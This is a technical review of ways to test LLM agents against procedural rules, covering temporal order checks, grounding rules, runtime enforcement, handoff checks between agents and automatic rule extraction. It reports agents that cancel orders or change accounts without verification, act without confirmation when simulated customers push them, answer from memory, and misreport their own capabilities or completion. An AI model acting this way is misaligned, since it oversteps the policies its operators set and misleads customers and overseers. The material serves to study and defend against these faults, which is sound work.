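| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4 | 15.3 | 0.735 | 71.1 | 0.823 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 0.831 | 76.7 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6 | 11.9 | 0.596 | 78.6 | 0.867 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8 | 29.2 | 0.789 | 91.1 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3 | 68.6 | 0.874 | 40.3 | 0.829 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5 | 11.1 | 0.617 | 30.0 | 0.717 |

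DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4 percent of the answers right but passed only 15.3 percent of the global order checks. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on order but got fewer than half of the answers right. Testing only the answers would have missed both models' results on order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when the procedure gets laborious, either by making calls in parallel that should be sequential or by relying on memory instead of tools.

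It is less clear whether the shortcuts did any harm. A single misplaced call in a sequence of up to 50 fails the global order check. The tools keep no state, so one call can affect another's result only if the agent passes a value between them. For example, in one template the agent applies `tool_b` to every item in a list and then adds up the results. Sending all the `tool_b` calls at once gives the same results sooner. Elkoussy and Perez refer to "step-boundary ordering", which suggests that their checker treats calls in the same response as out of order, but they don't report how many violations this caused.

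Many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's violations seem to have been harmless. It passed 95.0 percent of the checks on the number of calls and 96.1 percent of the checks on exact arguments. Some of these arguments are results of earlier calls, so an agent that hadn't waited for those results should have got many of the arguments wrong. Most of the misplaced calls were therefore probably independent of one another.

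The blocking experiment also suggests that many of the blocked calls weren't real mistakes, since blocking mostly real mistakes should lead to more correct answers. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, but the share of correct answers fell for five, including the three that started with the highest shares. The average share still rose by about 2 points because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B improved so much. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, blocking raised the global order figure from 15.3 to 66.4 percent, while correct answers fell from 94.4 to 71.1 percent. This isn't proof, because the warnings may also have confused the agent, or the retries may have used up its limited number of calls.

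An agent that ignores a procedure it was told to follow has still disobeyed, and in a hospital or a bank that can be enough to fail it. In the shop, requesting verification and cancellation in one response would be a serious fault, the one that AuditKIT catches by grouping calls. The problem in the benchmark is that it derives its order rules from a reference trace, so they constrain every call, including pairs that could come in either order. A tester who writes the rules by hand can restrict them to calls that really depend on each other. (How much work this takes is a question for the section on where the expected behaviour comes from.)

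Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Half of the reward came from $C$, and the rest came from correct answers and closeness to the reference trace. The model's share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13.4 to 57.2 percent, and its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775. Since the training combined all three parts of the reward, the result doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

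### A rule about where an answer comes from

Quantifiers can also connect the final message to the tool results, much as Gurram's validator does for prices and dates. Elkoussy and Perez's grounding rule is

$$\forall e \in \text{ent}(a).\; e \in \text{out}(\tau),$$

which requires every file path, function name and other identifier in the answer $a$ to occur in something the agent read during the run $\tau$. They tried it on 16 open-source Python repositories, with ten questions each about where a function or class is defined. Three models could list directories and read files. Half of the runs used a stricter prompt, which told the agent to use only what it had read and to refuse if that wasn't enough.

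Across all 1,917 runs, agents answered correctly and satisfied the rule at most 4.1 percent of the time with any model and prompt. With the normal prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7 percent of the questions correctly, but none of those answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the models answered from memory. This fits some runs well, such as one in which an agent that was asked about the plotting library matplotlib listed three directories, opened no file and confidently named the wrong one.

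But a correct answer can break the rule even when the model didn't rely on memory. Names that the agent saw only in a directory listing don't count, and a single unmatched name fails the whole answer. One long answer about another repository failed although 53 of its 76 names were grounded. That answer was also wrong, but it would have failed the rule even if it had been correct. If the models relied on memory, they should do better on famous repositories. The paper's main text reports that they did, with correct answers falling from 52 to 24 percent as popularity falls, but a table in the appendix reverses these numbers. The number of runs in each group suggests that the table's labels are swapped, but the discrepancy still weakens the evidence.

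The stricter prompt told agents to reply that they didn't know if they couldn't find the answer. These refusals satisfy the grounding rule because they contain no names to check. Refusals made up 91.7 percent of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded runs under this prompt, 71.4 percent of Gemma-4-31B's and 16.0 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's. So the prompt improved the grounding figures mostly by producing refusals. As with run 3, a second rule would fix this by requiring the answer to name a file.

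Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule's verdicts with those of a model judge that saw the whole trace. The two agreed on 77.6 percent of runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. Both called most answers ungrounded, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time even if their verdicts had been unrelated. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge 6.4 percent. These figures imply that both accepted the same answer in only about 2.5 percent of runs, so the rule rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted. One likely reason is that the judge's instructions allowed evidence from any tool result, including directory listings. The small overlap doesn't support Elkoussy and Perez's interpretation that the judge applied the rule and then asked for more. The low kappa shows that the two methods measure different things, but nobody compared either with human verdicts,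 so it is unknown which one is right.

### Events that no tool records

Temporal rules check the order of recorded events, but some important steps aren't recorded in the tool log. Tau-bench's policies require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes, but that confirmation appears only in the conversation. One solution is to have a model label each message and let ordinary code check the order of the labels. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that language models were very good at labelling individual statements. They were less dependable at evaluating a whole temporal rule, and stating the rule more precisely or adding its formula didn't reliably help.

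Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, solve the problem by giving the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which does nothing except record the customer's approval in the trace. A rule can then require this call before the change. This relies on the agent calling the tool only when the customer has really agreed. (Messages between agents are already separate events in many systems, so temporal rules can apply to handoffs directly.)

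### Applying the rules while a call is being written

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses temporal rules to control agents rather than to grade them. In its notation, the shop's rule would be roughly:

```
Before(cancel_order(order_id = a), True,
       v: verify_customer(order_id = b),
       a == b && output(v) == "verified")
```

Under this rule, the agent may call `cancel_order` only after it has called `verify_customer` for the same order and got a positive result. Agent-C's `Before` takes the later call as its first argument and is satisfied if that call never happens. AgentLTL's `Before` takes the earlier call first and fails if either call is missing, so copying a rule from one system to the other would change its meaning. Agent-C uses a separate condition, `Seq`, to require both calls.

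When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call before the tool runs and has the model write another. With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool's name and continue from there, but with models behind a company's server, it has to send the whole prompt again.

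Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on tau-bench's tasks and on 34 new ones in which the simulated customer tries to get the agent to break policy. Every run with Agent-C followed the rules, compared with 77.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs without it. Agent-C also raised the share of ordinary tasks that Sonnet completed within the rules from 66.1 to 69.3 percent, according to the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Qwen3-32B improved far more on the retail tasks, from 25.5 to 53.3 percent, but took 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, up from 333.

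The perfect score follows from the design, since Agent-C enforces the same rules that the test checks. The score shows that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show that the rules cover everything that matters to the shop. Agent-C would have prevented run 4 in the shop, but not the false message in run 3, because the agent wrote that message without making a call that a rule could block. A rule requiring the cancellation could have marked run 3 as an error when it ended, but it would also mark a run in which a customer asks to cancel and then changes her mind.

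## Checking messages and handoffs between agents

Suppose the shop splits the work between a front-desk agent, which verifies customers, and an orders agent, which cancels orders. The verification rule hasn't changed, but the orders agent now relies on the front-desk agent to have followed it. A test of this team therefore has to examine what the front-desk agent passes to the orders agent.

### What passes between agents

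Docker's *Handoff Tool* documentation distinguishes a handoff, in which the receiving agent takes over the conversation and replies to the user, from a delegated task, in which it does one piece of work and returns the result to the agent that asked. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a handoff when a specialist should write the next reply. Agents can also share a memory, such as a file that all of them read and write, and a test can check this memory like any other state.

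A handoff is often itself a tool call. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the model sees a handoff to an agent named "Refund Agent" as a tool called `transfer_to_refund_agent`. Developers can give this tool typed parameters, so a test can check it as exactly as a call to `cancel_order`. In the shop, the harness might record this:

```
front_desk  call    verify_customer     {"order_id": "A17", "email": "dana@example.com", "postcode": "4107"}
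front_desk  return  verify_customer     {"verified": true}
front_desk  call    transfer_to_orders  {"order_id": "A17", "verified": true, "note": "Wants to cancel. Not shipped yet."}
orders      call    cancel_order        {"order_id": "A17"}
orders      return  cancel_order        {"order_id": "A17", "status": "cancelled"}
```

A few lines of code can check everything in the handoff except the note. In it, the front-desk agent wrote that the kettle hasn't shipped, without looking that up. The claim happens to be true, but a check on names and fields would pass it even if it were false.

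The receiving agent usually gets more than these fields. By default, OpenAI's library passes it the whole conversation, and developers can add a filter that removes all tool calls. With that filter, the orders agent would not receive the result of `verify_customer` and would have only the front-desk agent's statement that the customer is Dana.

### Sender, receiver, fields, reply and ending

Developers split messages into parts long before language models. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes FIPA ACL, an older language for software agents, in which every message has fields for its sender, receiver and content. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines a message in much the same way, as $M = (\text{sender}, \text{receiver}, \mathcal{C}_M)$, where $\mathcal{C}_M$ is a list of typed objects. A test can check several things about such a message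 without interpreting any prose:

| Part | What the test requires | A fault in the shop that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | The sender may contact this receiver and isn't contacting itself | The front-desk agent sends the cancellation to the agent that writes newsletters |
| Fields | Every required field is present, and its value agrees with the request and earlier tool results | `verified` is true, but `verify_customer` returned false |
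| Reply | Each delegated task gets an answer that carries the same task number | The orders agent never reports back |
| Ending | The run stops after the required events, and within a limit on messages | The two agents go on thanking each other after the cancellation |

Some systems enforce parts of this themselves. In *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark in which agents exchange encrypted messages, the `send_message` tool returns an error if the receiver isn't one of the sender's permitted neighbours. A2A, a protocol for communication between separately built agents, gives messages identifiers for the task and the conversation. If a client's message contains both, they must match, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists four final states for a task: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. A test can require every delegated task to reach one of these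 states before the run ends. But the agent itself reports "completed", so that state doesn't prove the work was done, any more than the final message in run 3 does.

The most useful check on fields compares them with earlier tool results. If the front-desk agent passes on `"verified": true` without calling `verify_customer`, the orders agent will rely on that value and cancel the order. The rule "no cancellation before verification" correctly fails that run, but only the check on the handoff shows which agent made the mistake.

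*PCM* (2026) moves this check into the running system. A separate service that the agent can't control signs a log of the agent's tool calls. Each message the agent sends includes the log records that support each claim, so an agent asked to refund $120 can check the evidence first. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated warehouse, limits each message to one line about the sender's state, one line of observations and one short free sentence. The software rejects coordinates and quantities that the evidence doesn't support. Plans and comments still go into the free sentence, and comparing fields can't show whether a plan is sensible.

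### Oroboro and a team of three agents

Sheffler (2025), in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, applied order rules to a whole team of agents. Oroboro, Sheffler's Python package, borrows its notation from the languages that engineers use to check chip designs. A rule consists of predicates, which are true or false at a given event, and operators that combine them:

| Expression | Succeeds if |
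|---|---|
| `Pred(fn)` | the Python function `fn` returns true at the current event |
| `a + b` | `a` succeeds at this event and `b` at the next |
| `a >> b` | `a` fails, or `a` succeeds at this event and `b` at the next |
| `a \| b` | at least one of them succeeds |
| `a & b` | both succeed, with the same start and end |
| `a / b` | `a` matches, and `b` matches in the same event |
| `a * n`, `a * (n, m)` | `a` matches `n` times in a row, or between `n` and `m` times |

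The developer chooses what counts as an event. When a rule fails, Oroboro reports the events where the attempted match began and ended, and the part that didn't match.

The test system came from a tutorial for Google's Agent Development Kit. A Weather agent answers questions with the tool `get_weather`. It passes greetings to a Greeting agent, which has the tool `say_hello`, and goodbyes to a Farewell agent, which has `say_goodbye`. Any agent can pass control to another by calling `transfer_to_agent` with the other agent's name. The tutorial has no strict specification, so Sheffler drew a graph with five states, grouped by the agent in control. In this graph, the Greeting and Farewell agents each call their tool and immediately return control to the Weather agent.

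Sheffler could have programmed the whole graph as a state machine, but argues that this often specifies too much. Three rules cover the parts that matter:

```python
te1 = xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
te2 = xferToFarewell >> sayGoodbye + xferToWeather
te3 = xferToWeather >> (getWeather | xferToGreeting | xferToFarewell)
```

Each tool call is one event, and the six names stand for the three possible transfers and the three other tools. The first rule requires the next event after a transfer to the Greeting agent to be `say_hello`, and the one after that to be a transfer back. The second rule does the same for goodbyes. The third requires the next event after a return to the Weather agent to be a weather lookup or another transfer.

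Every run used the same two messages. The user first asked for a greeting and then the weather, without naming a city, and next asked about the weather in New York. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs produced no violations. Sheffler then gave the Greeting and Farewell agents a version of Llama 3.2 small enough to run on a laptop, and three of ten runs broke a rule. Sheffler prints one of them:

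| Event | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | transfer to Greeting | the first rule starts |
| 2 | `say_hello` | as expected |
| 3 | transfer to Greeting | first failure, because a transfer to Weather was due; the rule starts again |
| 4 | transfer to Weather | second failure, because `say_hello` was due |
| 5 | `get_weather` | the third rule is satisfied |

At event 3, the Greeting agent tried to return control but named itself as the receiver. It then told the user that it had no access to current weather and suggested checking a website. When the user asked about New York, control did reach the Weather agent, which correctly answered that it was sunny and 25°C. The run would have passed a test that compared only this last answer with an expected one.

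### How much the experiment shows

The rules caught a real fault, since the user got a false statement about what the system could do. But that statement was in the first reply, so a test that checked every reply might also have caught it. Sheffler calls text matching fragile but ran no text comparison alongside the rules, so the experiment doesn't show which method catches more. Checking that the sender and receiver were different agents would also have caught the fault, because no agent should transfer control to itself.

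The difference between the two setups is also weak evidence. If the choice of model made no difference and three violations fell at random among 20 runs, all three would land in the same group of ten about 21 percent of the time (the p-value of a two-sided Fisher test). The second rule probably went untested, because the user never said goodbye and the rule is satisfied automatically in that case.

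Requiring something at the next event is also strict. In Google's tutorial, the Greeting agent's instructions limit it to greeting the user and don't include handing control back. *Lesson 3*, a learner's post on a course forum, describes a similar team in which the Greeting agent kept control after greeting the user, then transferred directly to the Farewell agent when the user said "Thanks bye". The first rule would fail that run, although the right agent took over the goodbye. A looser rule would require `say_hello` at some point between a transfer to the Greeting agent and the next transfer. It would pass the learner's run but still fail Sheffler's at event 4.

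Sheffler concedes that such rules can't detect errors that depend on the meaning of a text or image. Developers also have to define the events and write the rules by hand, which could be a lot of work in a system larger than a tutorial example.

### Generating the rules and the runs

In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) try to automate that work with a tool that tests teams of agents built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework. One model reads the team's source code and writes a specification of which agents depend on which others, how a run should end, what each agent's task is and how it should use its tools. Another model lists the orders in which the agents may speak. In one application, a script writer works first, then a voice actor and a graphic designer in either order, and finally a director who assembles the video. This gives two permitted orders if the developers let the agents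 choose their own turns.

FLARE then runs the application many times, varying the temperature, the models and the agents' initial order. It prioritises variations that produce new behaviour, a technique called coverage-guided fuzzing. A third model compares the logs with the specification, and a fourth reviews its findings. On the video application, this revealed that the director couldn't end the run after making the video, because the settings didn't let an agent speak twice in a row.

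In 16 applications of 80 to 550 lines each, the runs covered 96.9 percent of the permitted speaking orders. FLARE reported 5 crashes and 56 other failures, whereas three older fuzzing tools found only crashes. Of the 56, four were violations of speaking order, 11 were problems with ending the run, 16 involved tools, and 25 concerned an agent's own task, as when an agent analysed property listings in Milan instead of Rome. So 15 of the 56 concerned speaking order or ending the run, which rules like Sheffler's can express directly.

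The failure count is uncertain. Three authors checked the specifications and found 61 of 64 parts correct, but they report no such check of the failures, which the models judged. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, the count rose from 56 to 67. Some failures may also occur only with a model or temperature that FLARE chose and the developers never use.

### Failure types that a structural check can detect

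The best-known list of failures in agent teams is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) derived its 14 types from traces of seven frameworks. Human annotators applied the types consistently (kappa of 0.88), and a language model then labelled a larger set of 1,642 traces. The table gives each type's share of the failures. The last column, which isn't part of MAST, gives an estimate of whether a test could detect the type from calls, senders, receivers, fields and order alone.

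| Failure type | Share (%) | Detectable from structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 | only if the requirement concerns a call or field |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5 | if the agent uses another role's tools |
| Repeating steps | 15.7 | yes, but some repeats are harmless |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8 | rarely |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 | yes |
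| Restarting the conversation | 2.2 | sometimes, from repeated opening steps |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8 | if a required field was missing |
| Drifting from the task | 7.4 | rarely |
| Withholding information | 0.85 | if the information has its own field |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 | if a later call should contain the value |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2 | rarely |
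| Stopping too early | 6.2 | yes |
| Verifying nothing, or too little | 8.2 | if the step is missing, not if it is superficial |
| Verifying incorrectly | 9.1 | no |

Only two types get a plain yes, and together they make up 18.6 percent of the failures. Repeated steps are easy to count, but a test that failed every repetition would reject run 2 in the shop. A structural check can find a missing verification but not a wrong one. This gap is serious because *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used MAST to classify failures in its own traces, found that verification failures strongly predict task failure.

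A stricter message format makes more of these types of failure detectable, since missing information is easy to notice when it has its own field. It doesn't necessarily make them rarer. Cemri and colleagues argue that standard formats don't fix misalignment between agents, because an agent can fill in a form correctly and still misjudge what another agent needs to know. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when agents have different owners and private data. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has a capability it needs. This is hard to detect from a message log, because the log doesn't contain the message that should have been sent.

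### Message protocols in 2026

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no general method for verifying arbitrary teams of agents, but considers checking their message protocols a tractable part of the problem. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses software to check each message against fixed conditions as agents negotiate, without trying to prove anything about all possible negotiations.

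Developers can get a proof that agents will never deadlock, meaning wait for one another forever, if they write the whole exchange as one program. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, which turns such a program into a separate program for each agent. In the paper's example, a planner sends a plan to a reviewer and an executor, and both report to an orchestrator. If the executor finishes first, an orchestrator that takes whichever message comes next could mistake the result for the review. ZipperGen adds a control message that tells the orchestrator to wait for the review. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that the resulting programs never deadlock. This guarantee holds whatever the models write, so testers can concentrate on the content of the messages.

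Order rules need more care when agents work at the same time. Suppose Dana changes her mind, and the front-desk agent sends "don't cancel" a second before the orders agent cancels A17. The message arrives a second after the cancellation. In a log sorted by sending time, the orders agent seems to have ignored an instruction that it hadn't yet received. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, avoids this by evaluating rules only on what an agent could know. Event $f$ is visible from event $e$, written $f \leq e$, if a chain of messages and steps within agents leads from $f$ to $e$. If $E_B$ contains the events of agent $B$, the latest one visible from $e$ is

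$$\text{last}_B(e) = \max\{f \in E_B : f \leq e\}.$$

A rule for the orders agent would then use the front-desk agent's latest visible event, which comes before Dana changed her mind. To apply this idea to finished runs, a harness has to record both when each message was sent and when it arrived.

A harness can also enforce a protocol by withholding tools. In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), the developer defines the states of a conversation, and the model receives only the tools allowed in the current state. When an agent hands work over, the receiver's allowance of tokens and tool calls comes out of the sender's, so the two agents can't use the same allowance twice.

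Sikaroudi tested this on tau-bench's airline tasks, whose policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change. The simulated customers first resisted by saying "just do it and stop asking". Standard agents made changes without a yes in 13 of 50 runs with GPT-4.1 and 29 of 128 with Claude Haiku 5.5. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 runs that broke this rule still got full marks because the database ended up as expected.

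With Concordat, no run contained an unconfirmed change. The design guarantees this, because the same search for "yes", "yep" or "yeah" unlocks the tools and counts the violations. The search is also a crude test of consent, since, as Sikaroudi points out, "yes, but not that one" would count as consent. Enforcement didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents completed, although the Haiku agent sometimes gave up and transferred an insistent customer to a human.

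## Where the expected behaviour comes from

Every check described so far assumes that somebody knows what the agent should do. In the shop, the expected behaviour is one sentence in the agent's instructions, "verify the customer before any cancellation". A real agent may have hundreds of rules, including some that the staff know but nobody has written down. The table shows four sources of expected behaviour that a tester can use and what each would provide for the shop's rule.

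| Source | What the tester needs | What it provides for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| An expert writes rules | a person who knows the business | the rule, if the expert thinks of it |
| A reference trace | one correct run | verification before cancellation, but also the optional lookup |
| A model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions | these texts | the rule, because the instructions state it |
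| A program learns patterns from recorded runs | many traces | the rule, if the agent usually keeps it |

A reference trace is quick to record, but it doesn't show which steps matter. Elkoussy and Perez generated their order rules from such traces, and the rules also imposed an order on calls that could come in either order. Many of the reference sequences that Gurram checked contradicted the request.

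### The cost of writing rules by hand

Experts can leave optional steps out of their rules, but their time is expensive. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) estimates that experienced annotators need 5 to 8 minutes to turn one requirement in a policy document into a rule. At that speed, 500 rules take 42 to 67 hours, not counting time to settle disagreements. The paper's automated pipeline processed four documents for about $20 in total. *SAGE* (2026), which derives rules from company guidelines, reports 70 to 85 minutes for one complex document, including 23 to 31 minutes of human review. It reports that this is roughly ten times faster than manual work, but the manual time is an expert's estimate, not a measurement.

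Writing expected results for individual test tasks adds work. *Willful Disobedience* counts 1,145 hand-written criteria for 93 tau2-bench tasks, about 12 per task.

Experts also make mistakes and disagree. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) say that translating manuals into formal rules is difficult even for experts. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that two annotators disagreed on what type of rule some sentences contained, although their overall agreement was good (kappa of 0.84).

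### Extracting rules from the agent's instructions

*Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to list the rules in an agent's instructions and tool definitions. The model may extract only what the text states, and must return an empty list if it finds nothing. The rules cover replies, the order of steps, forbidden sequences of calls, and arguments. For tau2-bench's airline agent, AgentPex found 68 rules about replies and 36 about order. Other model calls then grade existing traces against these rules, so nobody has to write test tasks.

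The method found many faults that the benchmark's own scoring had missed. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one rule. Many of the violations were harmless, as the section on state described, but in seven cases o4-mini changed a customer's account without authenticating the customer, which is the fault in run 4. Grading a trace took 139 seconds and cost about two cents.

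There is little evidence that AgentPex's judgements are correct. People reviewed 13 of the violations it reported and confirmed all of them, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 20 percent. Nine of ten sampled rules matched the instructions completely, and the tenth was missing a condition.

AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task, which goes beyond the stated rules. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings at a customer's request. AgentPex marked the run down partly because the agent hadn't looked the bookings up again afterwards, a step that came from the predicted plan. In the shop, such a plan could make the second lookup in run 2 compulsory and penalise run 1 for leaving it out.

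### Two translations that check each other

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch errors in extracted rules by having a model translate the same part of a manual twice. One translation is a set of checks for a particular task, such as "`cancel_order` comes after `verify_customer`". The other is a world model, which lists the conditions for running each tool and what the tool changes. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, then looks for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the two translations conflict.

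Suppose the checks for Dana's request omitted the verification. The solver would find a run that cancels A17 without verifying her, which passes the checks but violates the world model. If the checks instead required the optional lookup, the solver would find a run that the world model allows and that fails only that check. In both cases, a model proposes a repair and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds. People can review whatever remains unresolved.

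The system generated 703 test cases from six manuals, and 285 made it into the final benchmark. Anand and colleagues inspected all the automatically accepted cases and removed 12, but they didn't review the unresolved ones. They found no accepted case in which the model had made the same mistake in both translations. Such mistakes remain possible because the same model writes both translations from the same text. If the manual leaves out a rule, both translations may leave it out too.

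### Rules that nobody wrote down

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of this kind. Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The instructions require the agent to identify the user, and the tool requires a reservation number, but neither requires the user to own the reservation. A tool like AgentPex, which extracts only stated rules, has no rule to apply here.

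AgenTest therefore looks for rules in three places:

- **Tool definitions:** a model derives limits on arguments and dependencies between tools, as when one tool needs a number that only another can supply.
- **The agent's instructions:** the model extracts the stated rules, then rereads every passage that none of them cites.
- **General knowledge of the business:** the model proposes unstated rules, for example that customers may change only their own bookings.

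A filter removes proposed rules that no test could check, such as one requiring all passengers to be eligible to travel on the selected flight. The airline's instructions and data include nothing about eligibility, so no run could show a violation. The search produced 483 proposed rules, and 369 remained after AgenTest merged duplicates, filled gaps and filtered the list.

Many rules cover several situations, so AgenTest splits them. The airline's agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours ($C_1$), if the airline cancelled the flight ($C_2$), if it is in business class ($C_3$), or if the customer's insurance covers the reason ($C_4$). Each condition gives one case in which the agent may cancel. It must not cancel when

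$$\neg C = \neg C_1 \land \neg C_2 \land \neg C_3 \land \neg C_4.$$

This gives two forbidden cases, because the customer may have no insurance or insurance that doesn't cover the reason. A test in which only $C_1$ is false would be a poor test of the ban, since another condition might still allow the cancellation.

AgenTest writes each case in a format that software testers call Given-When-Then. One for the shop might be:

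- **Given** that A17 belongs to Dana and the person writing doesn't know her postcode,
- **when** this person asks the agent to cancel A17,
- **then** the agent must not cancel it.

The 369 rules became 551 such specifications. Human annotators judged 88.0 percent of them correct. The share was 100 percent for specifications from tool definitions, 91.2 percent for those from the instructions and 80.6 percent for those from general knowledge. Of the 66 incorrect ones, 30 had no support in their source, 19 contradicted the agent's instructions or tool documentation, and 17 left out a condition. One incorrect specification forbade duplicate items in an exchange, which the exchange tool explicitly allows. A wrong specification can fail good runs every time the team uses it, so someone who knows the business should read the list first.

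### From a specification to a test

To test a specification, AgenTest translates its "given" part into database conditions, such as "the order's status is delivered", and searches for a record that satisfies them. If it finds none, it alters an existing record. It then sets up a simulated user who knows the necessary identifiers and makes the request. For Bob's reservation, this user would be Alice, who has no access to Bob's private details.

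This worked for 504 of the 551 specifications. Of the other 47, 26 were incorrect and 21 required a state that the database can't represent.

Before each run, a model turns the "then" part into assertions, so the outcome can't influence the standard. Ordinary code checks the assertions about arguments, state and order. Claude Opus 5.5 judges those about the conversation. It must quote the trace as evidence, and the program checks that the quotation appears there. With an ordinary simulated user, code checked 85 percent of the assertions. Quan and colleagues also reviewed every run themselves and counted only the violations they confirmed.

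### Cooperative and difficult customers

In the first round of tests, the simulated user stated the request, answered questions and confirmed when the agent asked. The agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash violated only 6 specifications in these 504 runs. In two more rounds, the simulated users followed strategies from a library of 67. For example, a user might agree to a change before the agent had listed its details, narrowly miss a condition, or supply a value that the agent should look up itself. Across all three rounds, the tests found 89 violated specifications with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash.

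Comparing 6 with 89 exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the larger number comes from three times as many runs. But the share of runs with a violation also rose, from 1.2 percent with the cooperative user to about 11 percent with the others. AgenTest chose strategies based on which had worked before, but choosing them at random still found 84 violated specifications. So most of the benefit came from varying the customers, which a team can also do by hand. For example, the shop could add a customer who writes "yes, I confirm, just cancel it" before the agent has asked for a postcode.

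Quan and colleagues compared AgenTest with tau2-bench's own tasks, MANTRA's test cases, and IntellAgent, which generates scenarios from policy texts and has a model judge the conversations. The last two columns count the individual DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that failed each method's own check, and how many of these the researchers confirmed as rule violations.

| Method | Violated specifications, DeepSeek | Violated specifications, Qwen | Reported failures, DeepSeek | Confirmed |
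|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 5 | 8 | 28 | 7 (25.0%) |
| IntellAgent | 20 | 41 | 200 | 93 (46.5%) |
| MANTRA | 6 | 12 | 281 | 16 (5.7%) |
| AgenTest | 89 | 121 | 195 | 161 (82.6%) |

The other three methods together found 26 violated specifications on DeepSeek and 49 on Qwen. AgenTest had more runs than any of them, but it also did better with the same number of runs. In 278 runs, the size of tau2-bench's task set, it would have found about 20 on DeepSeek and 28 on Qwen. Counting violated specifications favours AgenTest, because the specifications come from AgenTest and each of its tests targets one of them.

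AgenTest still missed violations of 20 specifications on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that the other methods found. Most of these violations occurred in long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation. AgenTest gives each simulated user only one goal, so it can't reveal faults that arise when goals interfere with each other. The study also covers only two small models and one benchmark with three customer-service agents, so its counts can't be used to estimate how often larger models break rules.

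In 45 of the 89 cases on DeepSeek and 44 of the 121 on Qwen, the agent broke a rule that neither the instructions nor the tool definitions state. Quan and colleagues count these as defects of the whole agent, which a developer might fix by changing the instructions or the tools. That seems right for Bob's credit card, but less clearly so for a rule that a model inferred and no business has approved. Without these cases, AgenTest would still have found 44 on DeepSeek and 77 on Qwen.

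### Faults that the final state doesn't show

In 60 percent of the faulty runs on DeepSeek and 59 percent on Qwen, nobody could have detected the fault from the final state alone. The database hadn't changed in 42 percent of the faulty runs on DeepSeek and 37 percent on Qwen. The other runs with undetectable faults ended in a state that a correct run could also have produced, for instance after a change that the customer hadn't explicitly confirmed.

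Quan and colleagues treated a fault as visible only if no correct run could have ended in the same state. Even an ideal state check, one that accepts every correct outcome, would therefore have caught only about 40 percent of these runs. The share could differ in everyday use because it depends on which rules the tests target and how the simulated customers behave.

### Whether tau2-bench's 25 percent is fair

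The 25.0 percent in the table is the share of tau2-bench's failed runs in which reviewers confirmed that the agent had broken a rule. It doesn't mean the benchmark was wrong about the other three quarters, because the benchmark scores whether the agent completed the task. Suppose a customer's mobile data doesn't work, and the agent follows every rule but can't find the cause. The benchmark correctly fails this run, but the review counts the failure as unconfirmed. The figure is useful to someone who wants to treat the benchmark's failures as a list of rule violations.

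In MANTRA's tests, there is no simulated user and the agent is told not to ask for confirmation, so the reviewers behind its 5.7 percent figure didn't count runs in which the agent stopped to ask, or acted without a confirmation that the policy requires. IntellAgent is a fairer comparison, because its judge checks for policy violations too.

AgenTest's precision depended on the type of customer. Going by the reported totals, the reviewers confirmed 90.4 percent of its reports with difficult customers but only 50 percent (19 of 38) with the cooperative one. Real violations were much rarer with the cooperative customer, so mistaken reports made up a larger share.

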